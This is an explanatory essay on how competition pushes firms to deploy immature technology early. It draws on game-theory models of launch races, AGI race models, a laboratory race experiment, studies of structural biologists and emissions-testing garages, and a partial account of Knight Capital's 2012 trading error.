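# Competitive pressure and the premature deployment of immature technology

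## What premature deployment means and how to judge a case

Premature deployment means putting a technology into real use when more testing or more safeguards would have been worth the delay. Firms do it for several reasons, and the one people cite most readily is the risk of losing business to a competitor that doesn't wait. The practical question is whether anything changes after rivals push a firm to use a technology early and people are harmed.

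Writers on AI often treat the first half of that story as settled. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) cites Ford, which faced rising car imports in the 1960s, and Boeing, whose new flight-control software it attributes to rivalry and time pressure. One respondent in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expected AI firms to release models that the firms privately think will do harm, and cited the car and chemical industries as precedents.

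Such claims have some historical support. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, finds races to the bottom in American garment factories, meatpacking, steamboats, mining and early aviation. In a race to the bottom, each firm deploys earlier or less safely than the firms would choose if they decided together. But competition doesn't always reduce safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that liability, coordination and the commercial value of a reliable product can all counteract the pressure to cut safety. Anyone who claims that competition affected timing or safeguards therefore has to show it in the particular setting.

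### The terms

Two pizzerias on the same street will do for examples.

Competitive pressure is the loss of customers, revenue or position that a firm expects if it acts later than its rivals. For example, a business owner is under competitive pressure when she expects to lose her Friday orders to a rival across the road that is about to start delivering by electric bike.

A technology is immature if people do not yet know, or do not yet control, the important ways it can fail in the setting where they use it. A delivery bike would be immature, for example, if it braked well on a dry test track but nobody had ridden it downhill in the rain, fully loaded. Epic, a maker of hospital software, had a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in internal validation. In hospitals, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, it missed two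 thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the test data partly contained the diagnosis the tool was supposed to make.

Engineers can rate a technology's maturity on the nine "technology readiness levels" used in the *TRA Guide*, which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) published in 2020 for people who run large technical projects. Level 6 means that someone has demonstrated the system in a relevant environment, and GAO wants at least that before product development begins. The guide compares four products. The Comanche helicopter started with technologies at levels 3 to 5, and its costs grew by 101 percent and its schedule by 120 percent. An anti-armor munition that started at levels 2 and 3 ran 88 percent over on cost and 62 percent over on time. A satellite at level 6 and a Jaguar car at level 8 had no overruns. Four products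 are too few to prove much, and GAO says that changes of scope and funding also hurt the Comanche. The scale also measures readiness for the next stage of a project, not danger to bystanders. Still, the comparison offers little support for the idea that skipping the early work saves time.

Whether a deployment is premature, as defined above, depends on what the firm could have known at the time. The pizzeria owner deploys prematurely if she sends riders out on Friday when one wet afternoon of testing in the parking lot would have revealed the problem with the brakes. Using an immature technology isn't always premature, because at some point another month of tests costs more than it is likely to save.

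A safety margin is the distance between normal operation and serious harm. It can consist of spare time, limits, duplicate parts, human checks or the ability to undo a step. Examples include a speed limiter on a bike and ten spare minutes in a promised delivery time.

External harm is damage that a firm causes to others and does not fully pay for. For example, a pizzeria's delivery rider knocks down a pedestrian, who loses a month's wages, and the pizzeria's insurer covers only the hospital bill.

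A deployer is a company that uses an AI system in its own business, usually a system that another company built. The pizzeria becomes a deployer when it first lets a purchased AI assistant take telephone orders.

A correction is a lasting change in design, practice or rules made after harm. New brakes on every bike and a standing rule about rain tests would count, but flowers for the pedestrian, a week without deliveries or a fine would not.

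### Four sources of haste

People who say competition rushed a launch may mean any of four situations, and which one they mean affects what evidence to look for and what remedy to use.

The most obvious source of competitive pressure is a rival's product. Another firm has launched or is about to, and managers can name the product and the customers at stake. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied this pressure in a game where people could develop a technology safely or unsafely. Players responded to their opponent's last move and to their own position in the race, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The experiment doesn't show whether firms behave the same way.

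Haste can also come from a customer who wants a feature, or wants it by a certain date, and can take the order elsewhere. This is common in public procurement. GAO warns that contractors' managers may be too optimistic about how mature a technology is, especially before a contract is awarded, and that government program managers may accept an immature technology because its promised performance wins them funding. It lists protection for managers against "being coerced to accept immature technologies" among the benefits of a formal readiness assessment.

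A deadline set by a government or a stock exchange, such as the end of a subsidy or the opening of a new kind of trading, is the same for every firm. Competition can add to the pressure, since firms that miss an opening lose business to those that make it. But the authority that set the date can postpone it for everyone at once, so that no firm loses its place by waiting. Firms facing a rival's product have no such authority to appeal to.

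A manager may also feel a fear of missing out that isn't tied to any particular product, customer or date. In *Why do firms imitate each other?*, Lieberman and Asaba (2006) sorted theories of business imitation into two groups: those in which firms copy rivals to keep up with them or to reduce competition, and those in which firms follow others they believe are better informed. Fear of missing out belongs mostly in the second group. It is a weak reason to adopt a tool, because firms may all be copying one another when none of them is better informed.

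Surveys suggest that the fear of falling behind is common. In one reported by APMdigest, 64 percent of chief executives said this risk drives investment in some technologies before they clearly understand the value. In Cisco's *How CEOs see AI in 2026*, a survey of 2,500 chief executives, 65 percent feared missing opportunities by not investing enough. BCG (2026) found the motive more common among Western chief executives than among those in the East. Cisco sells equipment for AI and BCG sells advice about it, so both stand to gain from the worry. The answers also concern spending, and firms that invest early don't necessarily launch early.

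Only a rival's product counts as competitive pressure without further evidence. A customer's demand or a deadline counts if a rival is ready to meet it. A firm's fear of loss also counts, because the definition is based on the loss a firm expects. The proof of that fear has to come from what managers said and wrote, since there may be no sign of it in the market.

### Why hindsight misleads

After an accident, the launch tends to look reckless. The law article *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* distinguishes two errors in such judgments. Hindsight bias makes a bad outcome seem more predictable than it was. Outcome bias leads people to assume that whoever caused an accident was careless.

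The size of the first error is startling. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, built an experiment on a famous rule for negligence that Judge Learned Hand stated in 1947. Under that rule a person is careless to omit a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. In the experiment a city has to decide whether to keep an operator at a drawbridge through the winter, in case ice and debris pile up and cause a flood. The operator costs $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1,000,000, so the operator is worth paying for if the yearly chance of a flood is above 10 percent.

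In Kamin and Rachlinski's study, 25 students heard the evidence at a planning meeting before any flood, and 6 of them (24 percent) would have hired the operator. Another 51 heard nearly the same evidence at a trial after a flood, and 29 of them (57 percent) held that the city should have hired one. The judge warned about half of the trial group about hindsight and asked them to imagine other outcomes, but this made no difference. The participants were undergraduates who judged alone, without a jury's discussion, so the exact gap may not carry over to a court. Kamin and Rachlinski also raise the possibility that the planning group got it wrong, because people underrate a danger that has not yet struck (a "foresight bias"). Managers about to launch a product are in the same position as the planning group.

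Hand's rule also helps to say when a launch is premature. B becomes the cost of delay, P the amount by which further testing would cut the chance of an accident, and L the whole loss, whoever suffers it. Competition raises a firm's own B, because a customer who goes to a rival is a full loss to the firm but mostly a change of supplier to everyone else. The firm's L is lower because it leaves out harm the firm doesn't pay for. Suppose the city had expected to pay only $400,000 of the flood damage. Hiring the operator would then have been worthwhile for the city only if the chance of a flood exceeded 25 percent. At any chance between 10 and 25 percent, the city would have saved money by not hiring the operator, at the expense of people along the river.

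B is a real loss, however, and critics of a launch tend to forget it. People go without whatever the new technology would have done for them, and sometimes the old way of doing things is the dangerous one. Medicine has the clearest examples. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a man of 55 with a heart condition and chest pain. Waiting would leave him in pain, with a life expectancy of 65. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from it. Twenty students rated the physician's decision to operate on a scale from −3 to 3. They gave it 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, though the decision and the odds were the same.

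Twenty students is a small sample. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the test in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. They found a larger gap, of roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations, even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

Outcomes are still useful as evidence. After a disaster, a judge who cannot see what the decision maker knew may reasonably suspect that the danger looked higher beforehand. Baron and Hershey add that outcomes are most useful when decision makers have reason to deceive others about their information. Companies often have such a reason. Courts have no settled way to handle evidence from outcomes, and *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, calls their practice "scattershot". A sensible rule is to treat a failure as a good reason to examine the records and to judge the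 decision only after reading them, bearing in mind that people rarely examine the records of a hasty launch that went well.

### Five questions for a case

The best evidence of competitive pressure is a document dated before the launch in which someone weighs a test or safeguard against the schedule and cites a competitor as the reason to hurry. Testimony after an accident is weaker, because by then everyone involved has a reason to blame the market or to deny that it mattered. The presence of a rival is not enough on its own, since nearly every firm has one.

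The next question is what the firm knew before launch, or could easily have learned. A written warning looks more decisive after the event than before it. In the bridge experiment, a memorandum from the city's own disaster commission had named the danger and recommended that the city consider an operator, yet 19 of 25 people thought the cost unjustified. A warning should be weighed by how specific it was and how likely it made the harm look. A firm's ignorance needs weighing too. The early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns, and Google's Gemini image generator seems never to have been tested on historical figures. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes both as failures that look extremely obvious only in hindsight. That may be right, but a few hours of testing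 would probably have found either one, so the firms could have known about them.

It also helps to ask which margin was missing, because the answer replaces a vague charge of haste with a specific precaution whose cost can be estimated. Engineers can choose from several margins, including a default to a safe state when something breaks, a breaker that stops operations past a set threshold, duplicates of critical parts, and actions that an operator can reverse. If one of these would have stopped the harm, its cost and the delay it required can go into Hand's rule as B. If none would have, the argument that the launch was premature has to rest on missing tests, and it may be weak.

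One question in judging a case is who bore the harm. A firm that takes the loss itself has a strong reason to learn from it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the *International AI Safety Report* that firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. AI adds a further difficulty because responsibility is divided among the model's developer, the application's builder, the deployer and the user. Unlike a pedestrian who can point to the bike that hit her, someone who acted on a wrong answer from a company's chatbot may not know whose system produced it.

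The final questions are what changed, how quickly, and whether the change lasted. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that races to the bottom end once regulation makes firms carry the costs of poor safety, and that this is easier in transport, where people can usually trace a crash to a product, than in social media, where researchers still dispute the harm. If that is right, corrections should come sooner where the cause is plain. But Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait leave people exposed. And if hindsight leads courts to judge past precautions too harshly, firms will spend more on safety than the danger warrants. A rule that follows an accident is therefore evidence that something changed, but it takes longer to find out whether the change was right and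 whether firms still keep to it once the accident has left the news.

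## Does competition make firms launch too early? Theory and measurements

Competition can push a firm to launch earlier, but it also gives the firm a reason to wait, because it can watch what happens to a rival that launches first. Which effect is larger depends mostly on how much of the market the first firm keeps, how good the tests are and who pays for an accident. Economists have recently put these quantities into one model, which is simple enough to work through by hand. The measurements are less directly related to the subject and come from a laboratory game, biologists racing to publish and garages that test car emissions.

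### One firm deciding alone

Standard investment theory predicts that firms will delay investing when the outcome is very uncertain, as Tan notes in *The Suicide Region*, a paper on the race to build advanced AI. The case of a firm with no rival provides a baseline for seeing how competition affects that prediction.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) begin with a single firm that can launch a new technology now, launch it one period later or never launch it. They have AI developers in mind, though they think the model also fits self-driving cars. The technology is either safe or unsafe, and the firm knows only the chance λ that it is unsafe. A safe technology earns the firm a profit of 1 in each period and gives consumers a benefit of C. An unsafe one causes an accident as soon as the firm launches it. The accident costs society D, and the firm is liable for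 L of that. The firm then withdraws the product, which does no further harm.

The second period counts δ times as much as the first. A firm that launches at once can expect

(1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL

because it either earns a profit in both periods or pays for one accident and leaves.

A firm that waits spends the first period testing. The test never condemns a safe technology, but it catches an unsafe one only with probability β. If the test finds nothing, the firm launches in the second period. Waiting is then worth

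δ[(1 − λ) − λ(1 − β)L]

or nothing, if that sum is negative and the firm drops the product.

Suppose a pizzeria owner is thinking of buying delivery bikes with a new type of brake. The chance that the brakes are unsafe is 20 percent, both seasons count equally (δ = 1), and a season of testing would reveal any fault (β = 1). Measured in seasons of delivery profit, launching at once is worth 1.6 − 0.2L to her and waiting is worth 0.8. If an accident would cost her five seasons' profit (L = 5), launching at once is worth 0.6, so she waits. If it would cost her less than four, she launches.

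Her decision depends heavily on how many bad brakes the test catches. With the same liability of 5, a test that catches 70 percent makes waiting worth only 0.5, so she does better to launch. She waits only if the test catches more than 80 percent. Choi and colleagues show that when both periods count equally, a test that catches fewer than half of unsafe technologies does not affect a lone firm's decision at any level of liability. Launching also tests the technology, and in this model it always reveals correctly whether the technology is safe.

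Society's calculation has the same form as the firm's, with 1 + C in place of the profit and D in place of the liability. Launching at once is worth (1 − λ)(1 + δ)(1 + C) − λD. Divide this by 1 + C and the result is the firm's own formula, with D/(1 + C) where L used to be. The same goes for the value of waiting. A lone firm therefore makes the choice that is best for everyone if

L = D/(1 + C)

Here the firm pays less than the full damage, because a firm that paid for all the harm but collected only part of the benefit would wait too often. Suppose that C is 3 and D is 12, and that an early launch is worth 4.0 to society and waiting is worth 3.2. An owner who had to pay all 12 would still wait, because she would expect to lose 0.8 by launching. With a liability of 3, she would expect 1.0 from launching and 0.8 from waiting, so she would launch.

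### A second firm across the road

Now suppose that the pizzeria across the road is considering the same bikes. In the model, two firms in the market together each get half the profit or bear half the damages that a lone firm would have. If only one of them launched in the first period and its product proved safe, it keeps a share k of the market, greater than one half, when the other enters. The first-mover advantage is the amount by which k exceeds one half. According to Choi and colleagues, this advantage can come in AI from the data that users supply, or from the difficulty of switching assistants once one has learned a user's habits.

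The two firms' risks may also be correlated. If the correlation ρ is 0, the risks are independent, and if it is 1, the technologies are either both safe or both unsafe. The two pizzerias buy from the same manufacturer, so ρ is 1. The first to deliver keeps 80 percent of the customers (k = 0.8).

With a perfect test and perfectly correlated risks, the formulas for one firm's expected payoff are fairly short:

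- Both wait: δ(1 − λ)/2
- It launches alone: (1 − λ)(1 + δk) − λL
- It waits while its rival launches: δ(1 − λ)(1 − k)
- Both launch: ½[(1 − λ)(1 + δ) − λL]

The table gives the results for the pizzerias at three levels of liability.

| Liability L | Both wait | Launch alone | Wait while the rival launches | Both launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
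| 8 | 0.40 | −0.16 | 0.16 | 0.00 |

At a liability of 5, the lone owner waited, but with a rival she launches. If the rival waits, she gets 0.44 by launching and 0.40 by waiting. If the rival launches, she gets 0.30 by launching and 0.16 by waiting. She does better by launching in either case, and so does the rival, so both launch and get 0.30 each. If both had waited, each would have got 0.40.

At a liability of 6 there are two stable outcomes: both firms wait or both launch. In either case, neither firm gains by changing its decision alone, but each gets half as much when both launch as when both wait. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. They use the phrase more narrowly than most people do, since the firm in their model is right that it will lose out if its rival launches, but can't be sure that the rival will wait.

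At 8, nobody launches early. The behavior changes at liabilities of 5.2 and 6.4.

In general, when the test is perfect, the outcome depends on the loss a lone firm would expect from the first period alone, λL − (1 − λ), and the gain from launching first, which is δ times the chance that both technologies are safe times (k − ½). If the gain exceeds the loss, both firms launch. If the gain is between half the loss and the whole loss, both launching and both waiting are stable outcomes. If the gain is less than half the loss, both firms wait. For the pizzerias, the gain is 0.24 and the loss at a liability of 5 is 0.2, so both launch.

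In this model, liability law alone can fail to get the timing right. If C is 3 and D is 20, a liability of exactly 5 makes a lone firm choose as society would. Two firms with the same liability launch early, even though society gets 2.4 from an early launch and 3.2 if everyone waits. A court could stop them by raising the liability above 6.4, but when tests are imperfect, a higher liability also keeps some worthwhile products off the market. Choi and colleagues would rather reduce the first-mover advantage, for instance with public support for AI models that anyone can download. Where that isn't enough, they see a case for direct rules on risky launches.

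Whether firms race to launch depends on how much of the market the first firm keeps. At a liability of 5, launching is the better choice whatever the rival does only if the first firm keeps more than 75 percent. If it keeps less than 62.5 percent, both firms wait. So a claim that competition forced an early launch should include some reason to think that latecomers do badly.

The correlation matters too. If the two pizzerias bought from unrelated manufacturers (ρ = 0), each would get 0.48 if both waited and 0.472 if it launched alone, so both could keep waiting. A firm that waits might find that its rival's product has failed, leaving it the whole market, but that can't happen when both products have the same weak point. Choi and colleagues think shared weak points are a real concern in AI, where many products derive from a few large models.

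A more doubtful assumption is that when both firms launch an unsafe product, each pays half the damages that a lone firm would have paid, because each has half the customers. This is reasonable for bikes, where half the deliveries should mean about half the accidents, but less so if one bad failure can ruin a firm of any size. If each pizzeria had to pay the full 5, launching together would cost each of them 0.2, and an owner whose rival had launched would prefer to wait. One firm would still launch hastily, but the other would follow later.

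Firms that decide together may still make choices that harm others. Three German carmakers coordinated to limit the size of the tanks for the fluid that cleans diesel exhaust. Smaller tanks left more room in the trunk, but a car that uses less of the fluid per mile emits more nitrogen oxides, which harm the people who breathe them.

### When firms wait too long

In the same model, firms can also launch too late. If the risks are correlated, a firm that waits can learn from the other's launch whether its own product is safe.

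Suppose the two pizzerias have a liability of 7.5 and a test that catches 70 percent of bad brakes, with the other numbers unchanged. If both launch at once, each can expect 0.05. If both wait, each can expect 0.0175, because the test may miss a fault and the accident then happens a season later. But an owner whose rival launches gets 0.16 by waiting to see whether anyone gets hurt, and an owner who launches alone can expect to lose 0.06. So each waits for the other to launch, although they would be better off if both launched at once.

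Competition can therefore delay a launch that both firms would have made together. Choi and colleagues find this more likely when tests are poor, because a firm can then learn more from a rival's experience than it can find out for itself. They also find that as the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, competition first produces a race to the bottom, then too much waiting, and finally no distortion, because the danger is so great that nobody would launch early with or without a rival. Competition therefore does more harm with some less dangerous technologies than with the most dangerous ones, at least among firms that know the odds and bear a fair share of the damage.

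Those are large qualifications. The firms in the model agree on λ, but real managers who want to launch may persuade themselves that it is small. The model also leaves out spending on safety, so firms can choose when to launch but not how much care to take. Finally, it assumes that a firm can withdraw a failed product before it does more harm, which is harder for a hospital that has moved all its records into a new computer system than for a pizzeria that can lock its bikes away.

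### More rivals and a shared disaster

Other recent models include the choice between speed and safety. They concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. One of their assumptions is that a bad enough failure would hurt every competitor.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and the risk of disaster rises. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Dziuda told the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well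 take part and hope to win.

Their results don't all support restraining firms. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but it can raise or lower the risk, depending on the size of the market. With few firms, some of the extra money may go to safety.

The risk of a shared disaster can also make rivals careful. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Once the leading firm gets ahead of that research, a disaster may end both firms' profits. If the danger is low, both race. If it is high, racing is no longer stable and the firms hold back, each knowing that the other would also suffer. At levels of danger in between, either pattern can last, much as with the pizzerias at a liability of 6. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress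 for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of competition for a commercial prize from the effect of external harm. In the main scenario, three racing labs pass through the critical phase of AI development in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule. Removing the prize first closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. The prize's share is smaller if the external harm is removed first, and it averages 65 percent over the two orders. That average falls to 44 percent if the assumed danger is lower.

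Gan chose how strongly the prize motivates the labs so that they would race as fast as the scenario assumed. The percentages are therefore not measurements, and the model can't show whether real labs are that strongly motivated. The result for a lab that slows down on its own is more useful. Its rivals only partly match the slowdown, and the risk falls by much less than under a rule that binds every lab.

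These models need changes before they can be applied to ordinary products. When a trading program or a robotaxi fails, the rival firms usually survive, and some gain customers. This removes the main reason for mutual restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model but leaves the reasons for haste.

### A race in the laboratory

People don't always behave as models predict, which is a reason to study races experimentally. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment with 338 participants from 172 pairs, recruited online. Each participant played a company competing with one other to develop a technology.

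In every round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. An unsafe choice also immediately earned 2.4 instead of 1 against an opponent who chose safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 against one who chose unsafe. The game lasted at least five rounds and after that had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, but a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

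The researchers preregistered two hypotheses. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60, and they expected a player's taste for risk, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe choices. The data supported neither hypothesis, and unsafe choices were almost equally frequent in the two groups. The researchers later added the 10 percent group to test a prediction that differences would appear at lower risk.

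They then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was imitation. When a player was level with the opponent and had just chosen safe development, the odds of choosing unsafe development next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Players who began with unsafe choices also tended to keep making them.

The finding in the paper's title is less certain. When both players had just played safe, those who were further ahead made fewer unsafe choices, but the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048) when the analysis included each player's first move, and not significant (p = 0.113) without those moves. For players who had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way. Since these analyses were unplanned, researchers should repeat the experiment with falling behind as the registered hypothesis before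 anyone bases policy on the finding.

Even a successful replication wouldn't show that competition causes unsafe launches. Every participant had a rival, so there was no comparison group without one, and unsafe choices paid better in each round even without the prize. The players also risked only their own winnings, so the game leaves out harm to others. It does offer a plausible way for haste to spread, in which one firm takes a risk and its rival copies the move.

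### Biologists who fear coming second

Science allows a better test than most industries because its races have dates, winners and objective measures of quality. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. These biologists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which grades every structure on how well it fits the experimental data. One measure is resolution, roughly the finest detail the data can reveal, which a hurried scientist can't fake.

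Hill and Stein reasoned that important proteins attract more competitors. They estimated each structure's potential by predicting how often other scientists would cite it, using only information available before the research began. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 4 percentage points, or 60 percent, more likely to be the object of a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished the high-potential structures more than two months faster, but the structures' quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, a large difference.

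Difficulty does not seem to fully explain why the structures of important proteins are of poorer quality, though these proteins may be harder to work out. When Hill and Stein controlled for difficulty as well as they could, the result hardly changed. They also looked at some publicly funded teams that have the job of filling gaps in the archive and care less about being first. Only about 20 percent of these teams' structures ever appear in a journal, against more than 80 percent of everyone else's. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the link between importance and poor quality should have been just as strong for these teams, but it was weaker.

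The most direct evidence comes from a survey experiment that randomly varied how much competition researchers in several fields believed they had on a project. Those who thought a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks. This is close to the evidence one would want from a firm, although what people say they would do in a survey may differ from what they do in practice.

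The harm from rushing was mostly wasted money. Later teams eventually recovered most of the lost quality, but improving a structure usually takes an entirely new experiment, which costs about $120,000. It would have been cheaper for the first team to take its time. Hill and Stein estimate the total waste since 1971 at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion, or $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion allowing for more uncertainty about the price of an experiment.

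Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured what happens to scientists who come second. Scientists who are scooped are nearly 20 percent less likely to have their projects appear in a top journal, according to a summary by iSchools, a group of university information schools. The penalty is real but not ruinous, and the 877 structural biologists in a survey overestimated both its size and the chance of suffering it.

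If managers are like these biologists, better information about how much a firm loses by launching second would slow some races to the bottom. In the pizzeria example, an owner launches at a liability of 5 if she believes that the first firm keeps 80 percent of the market. If the true figure is 60 percent, she and her rival have both launched earlier than they needed to.

A blurred protein structure wastes the time of other scientists, who know how to check its grade before relying on it. Buyers of a new technology, by contrast, can seldom look up a grade, and a fault may injure someone who never bought it. The study is good evidence that people facing a rival check their work less, but weaker evidence about how often that leads to serious harm.

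### Garages that pass dirty cars

Competition can harm outsiders in vehicle emissions testing, because drivers want their cars to pass even when they pollute too much. New York State requires drivers to have their cars tested at private garages, gas stations and dealers. A driver whose car fails has to pay for repairs, and can go to a different station the next year. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, found that drivers were 11 percent less likely to return to a station that had failed them. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations couldn't compete by charging less.

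Bennett and colleagues analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010, and counted how many other stations were within 0.2 miles of each one. The average pass rate was 93 percent. One more competitor nearby raised it by 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after adjustment for neighborhood, mileage, year, make and model. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so an increase of 0.07 points means that about one in every hundred failing cars would pass instead.

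Did competition do this, or do stations in busy areas differ in some other way? Several details point to competition:

- **Tests that are easier to cheat on.** A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault codes just before a test. The car's self-checks then stay incomplete until someone has driven it for a while. New York allowed two incomplete checks on cars built before 2001 and only one on newer cars. Competition had a larger effect on the older cars, where the trick works better.
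- **New stations.** Stations in their first year were more likely than established ones to respond to competition with leniency. They had few regular customers and a good chance of going out of business.
- **Loyal customers.** Competition had little effect on results for luxury cars, whose owners are less likely to switch stations.

The last comparison is with stations that test only their own fleet, such as those of a police department or a telephone company. These stations have no customers to lose, and their pass rates fell as the number of neighbors rose. This fits the theory in one respect, since they didn't become more lenient, but it also suggests that location affects test results in ways the study didn't capture.

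In 2010 the state's inspectors carried out nearly 7,000 audits, some of them undercover, and the state revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109. Despite this enforcement, more competition was associated with more leniency, though the effect of one extra rival was small.

The study doesn't address timing, since the stations weren't launching anything, and the leniency in question was illegal. It is relevant to early launches because the driver got a pass and the station kept a customer, while the public was exposed to the pollution. A firm that releases an immature product early may be in a similar position if its customers enjoy the new feature and somebody else is exposed to the fault.

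Competition often helps customers when they themselves suffer from poor quality. Bennett and colleagues cite research in which car dealers and supermarkets facing more competition kept more stock, so shoppers were more likely to find what they wanted, although other studies of stock levels found the reverse. A pizzeria that delivers cold pizza will lose customers to a competitor, but customers are much less likely to ask whether its delivery vehicles have safe brakes, since faulty brakes endanger other road users.

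## Knight Capital's trading error of August 2012

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a stock-trading firm in Jersey City, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes after installing new software on seven servers and missing the eighth. Knight bore most of the loss itself. The software was for a trading program that the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) opened that morning, partly to win business back from firms like Knight. There is some evidence that competition rushed the launch, but there is much stronger evidence of poor engineering, and Knight had made one of the mistakes nine years earlier.

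### Order routers and the contest for speed

When someone sells 1,000 shares through an online broker, the broker often passes the order to a firm like Knight, which either buys the shares itself or looks for a buyer on one of many exchanges and private markets. A program called an order router chooses where to send the order and how to divide it. Traders call the customer's order the "parent" and the pieces its "children". The router needs a running count of the shares sold, because it has to stop once the children have sold 1,000 in total.

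Trading firms compete for brokers' orders partly on speed. Six weeks before the error, Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, told Congress that a small investor's order took less than a second on average, down from nearly 12 seconds in 2004. He credited competition for this and for more than $300 million in better prices that firms like Knight gave investors in 2011 (Joyce, 2012, *Testimony of Mr. Thomas M. Joyce*). The gain in speed was real, although Joyce cited it while arguing against new limits on such firms.

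The firms also race one another over far shorter times. If a firm has offered to sell a share at $10.00 and news raises the share's value to $10.01, a fast rival can buy at the old price before the firm withdraws the offer. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* explains that this is why firms pay for early price data and for space to put their computers next to the exchange's.

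Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, measured these races using London Stock Exchange records that include failed attempts to trade, and so show who lost as well as who won. In the shares of Britain's 100 largest listed companies, a race took place about once a minute per company. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and they made up about 20 percent of trading volume. The average prize was only about half the smallest step in price, but together the races added about $5 to the cost of trading $100,000 of shares. Aquilina and colleagues estimated the worldwide stakes at around $5 billion a year. Six firms accounted for more than 80 percent of the wins and losses.

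This contest is about reaction time, so it doesn't show that Knight launched anything too early. It matters here because speed reduces a safety margin, the time a person has to notice a fault and step in. *Cost of glitch for Knight Capital* (Rexrode, 2012) reports that the Dow Jones index dropped nearly 600 points in five minutes during the "Flash Crash" of May 2010.

### How a function unused since 2003 began to trade

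The fullest account of the error is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

Knight's router had a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in the router's code and did not test Power Peg again. From then on, Power Peg could send orders but had no working way to stop, and nobody noticed because the function was not in use.

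In 2012 Knight wrote new code, meant to replace Power Peg, for the NYSE's program. The programmers reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on an order that determines which function the router runs. A "yes" started the new function on a server with the new code, but it started Power Peg on a server with the old code.

Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time over successive days. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

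At about 8:01 on the morning of August 1, the router handled some orders for trading before the market opened at 9:30. An internal system began sending emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the opening. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and the staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it had no count of the shares already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that record never reached the router.

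Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving 397 million shares, while processing 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. In 74 others, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it didn't own and would have to buy back. Some prices moved sharply. Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14.

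The staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading, and one of their repairs made things worse. They removed the new code, which had come into use that day, from the seven servers that were working properly. This left Power Peg in its place, and because incoming orders still carried the flag, those servers began to fail in the same way as the eighth.

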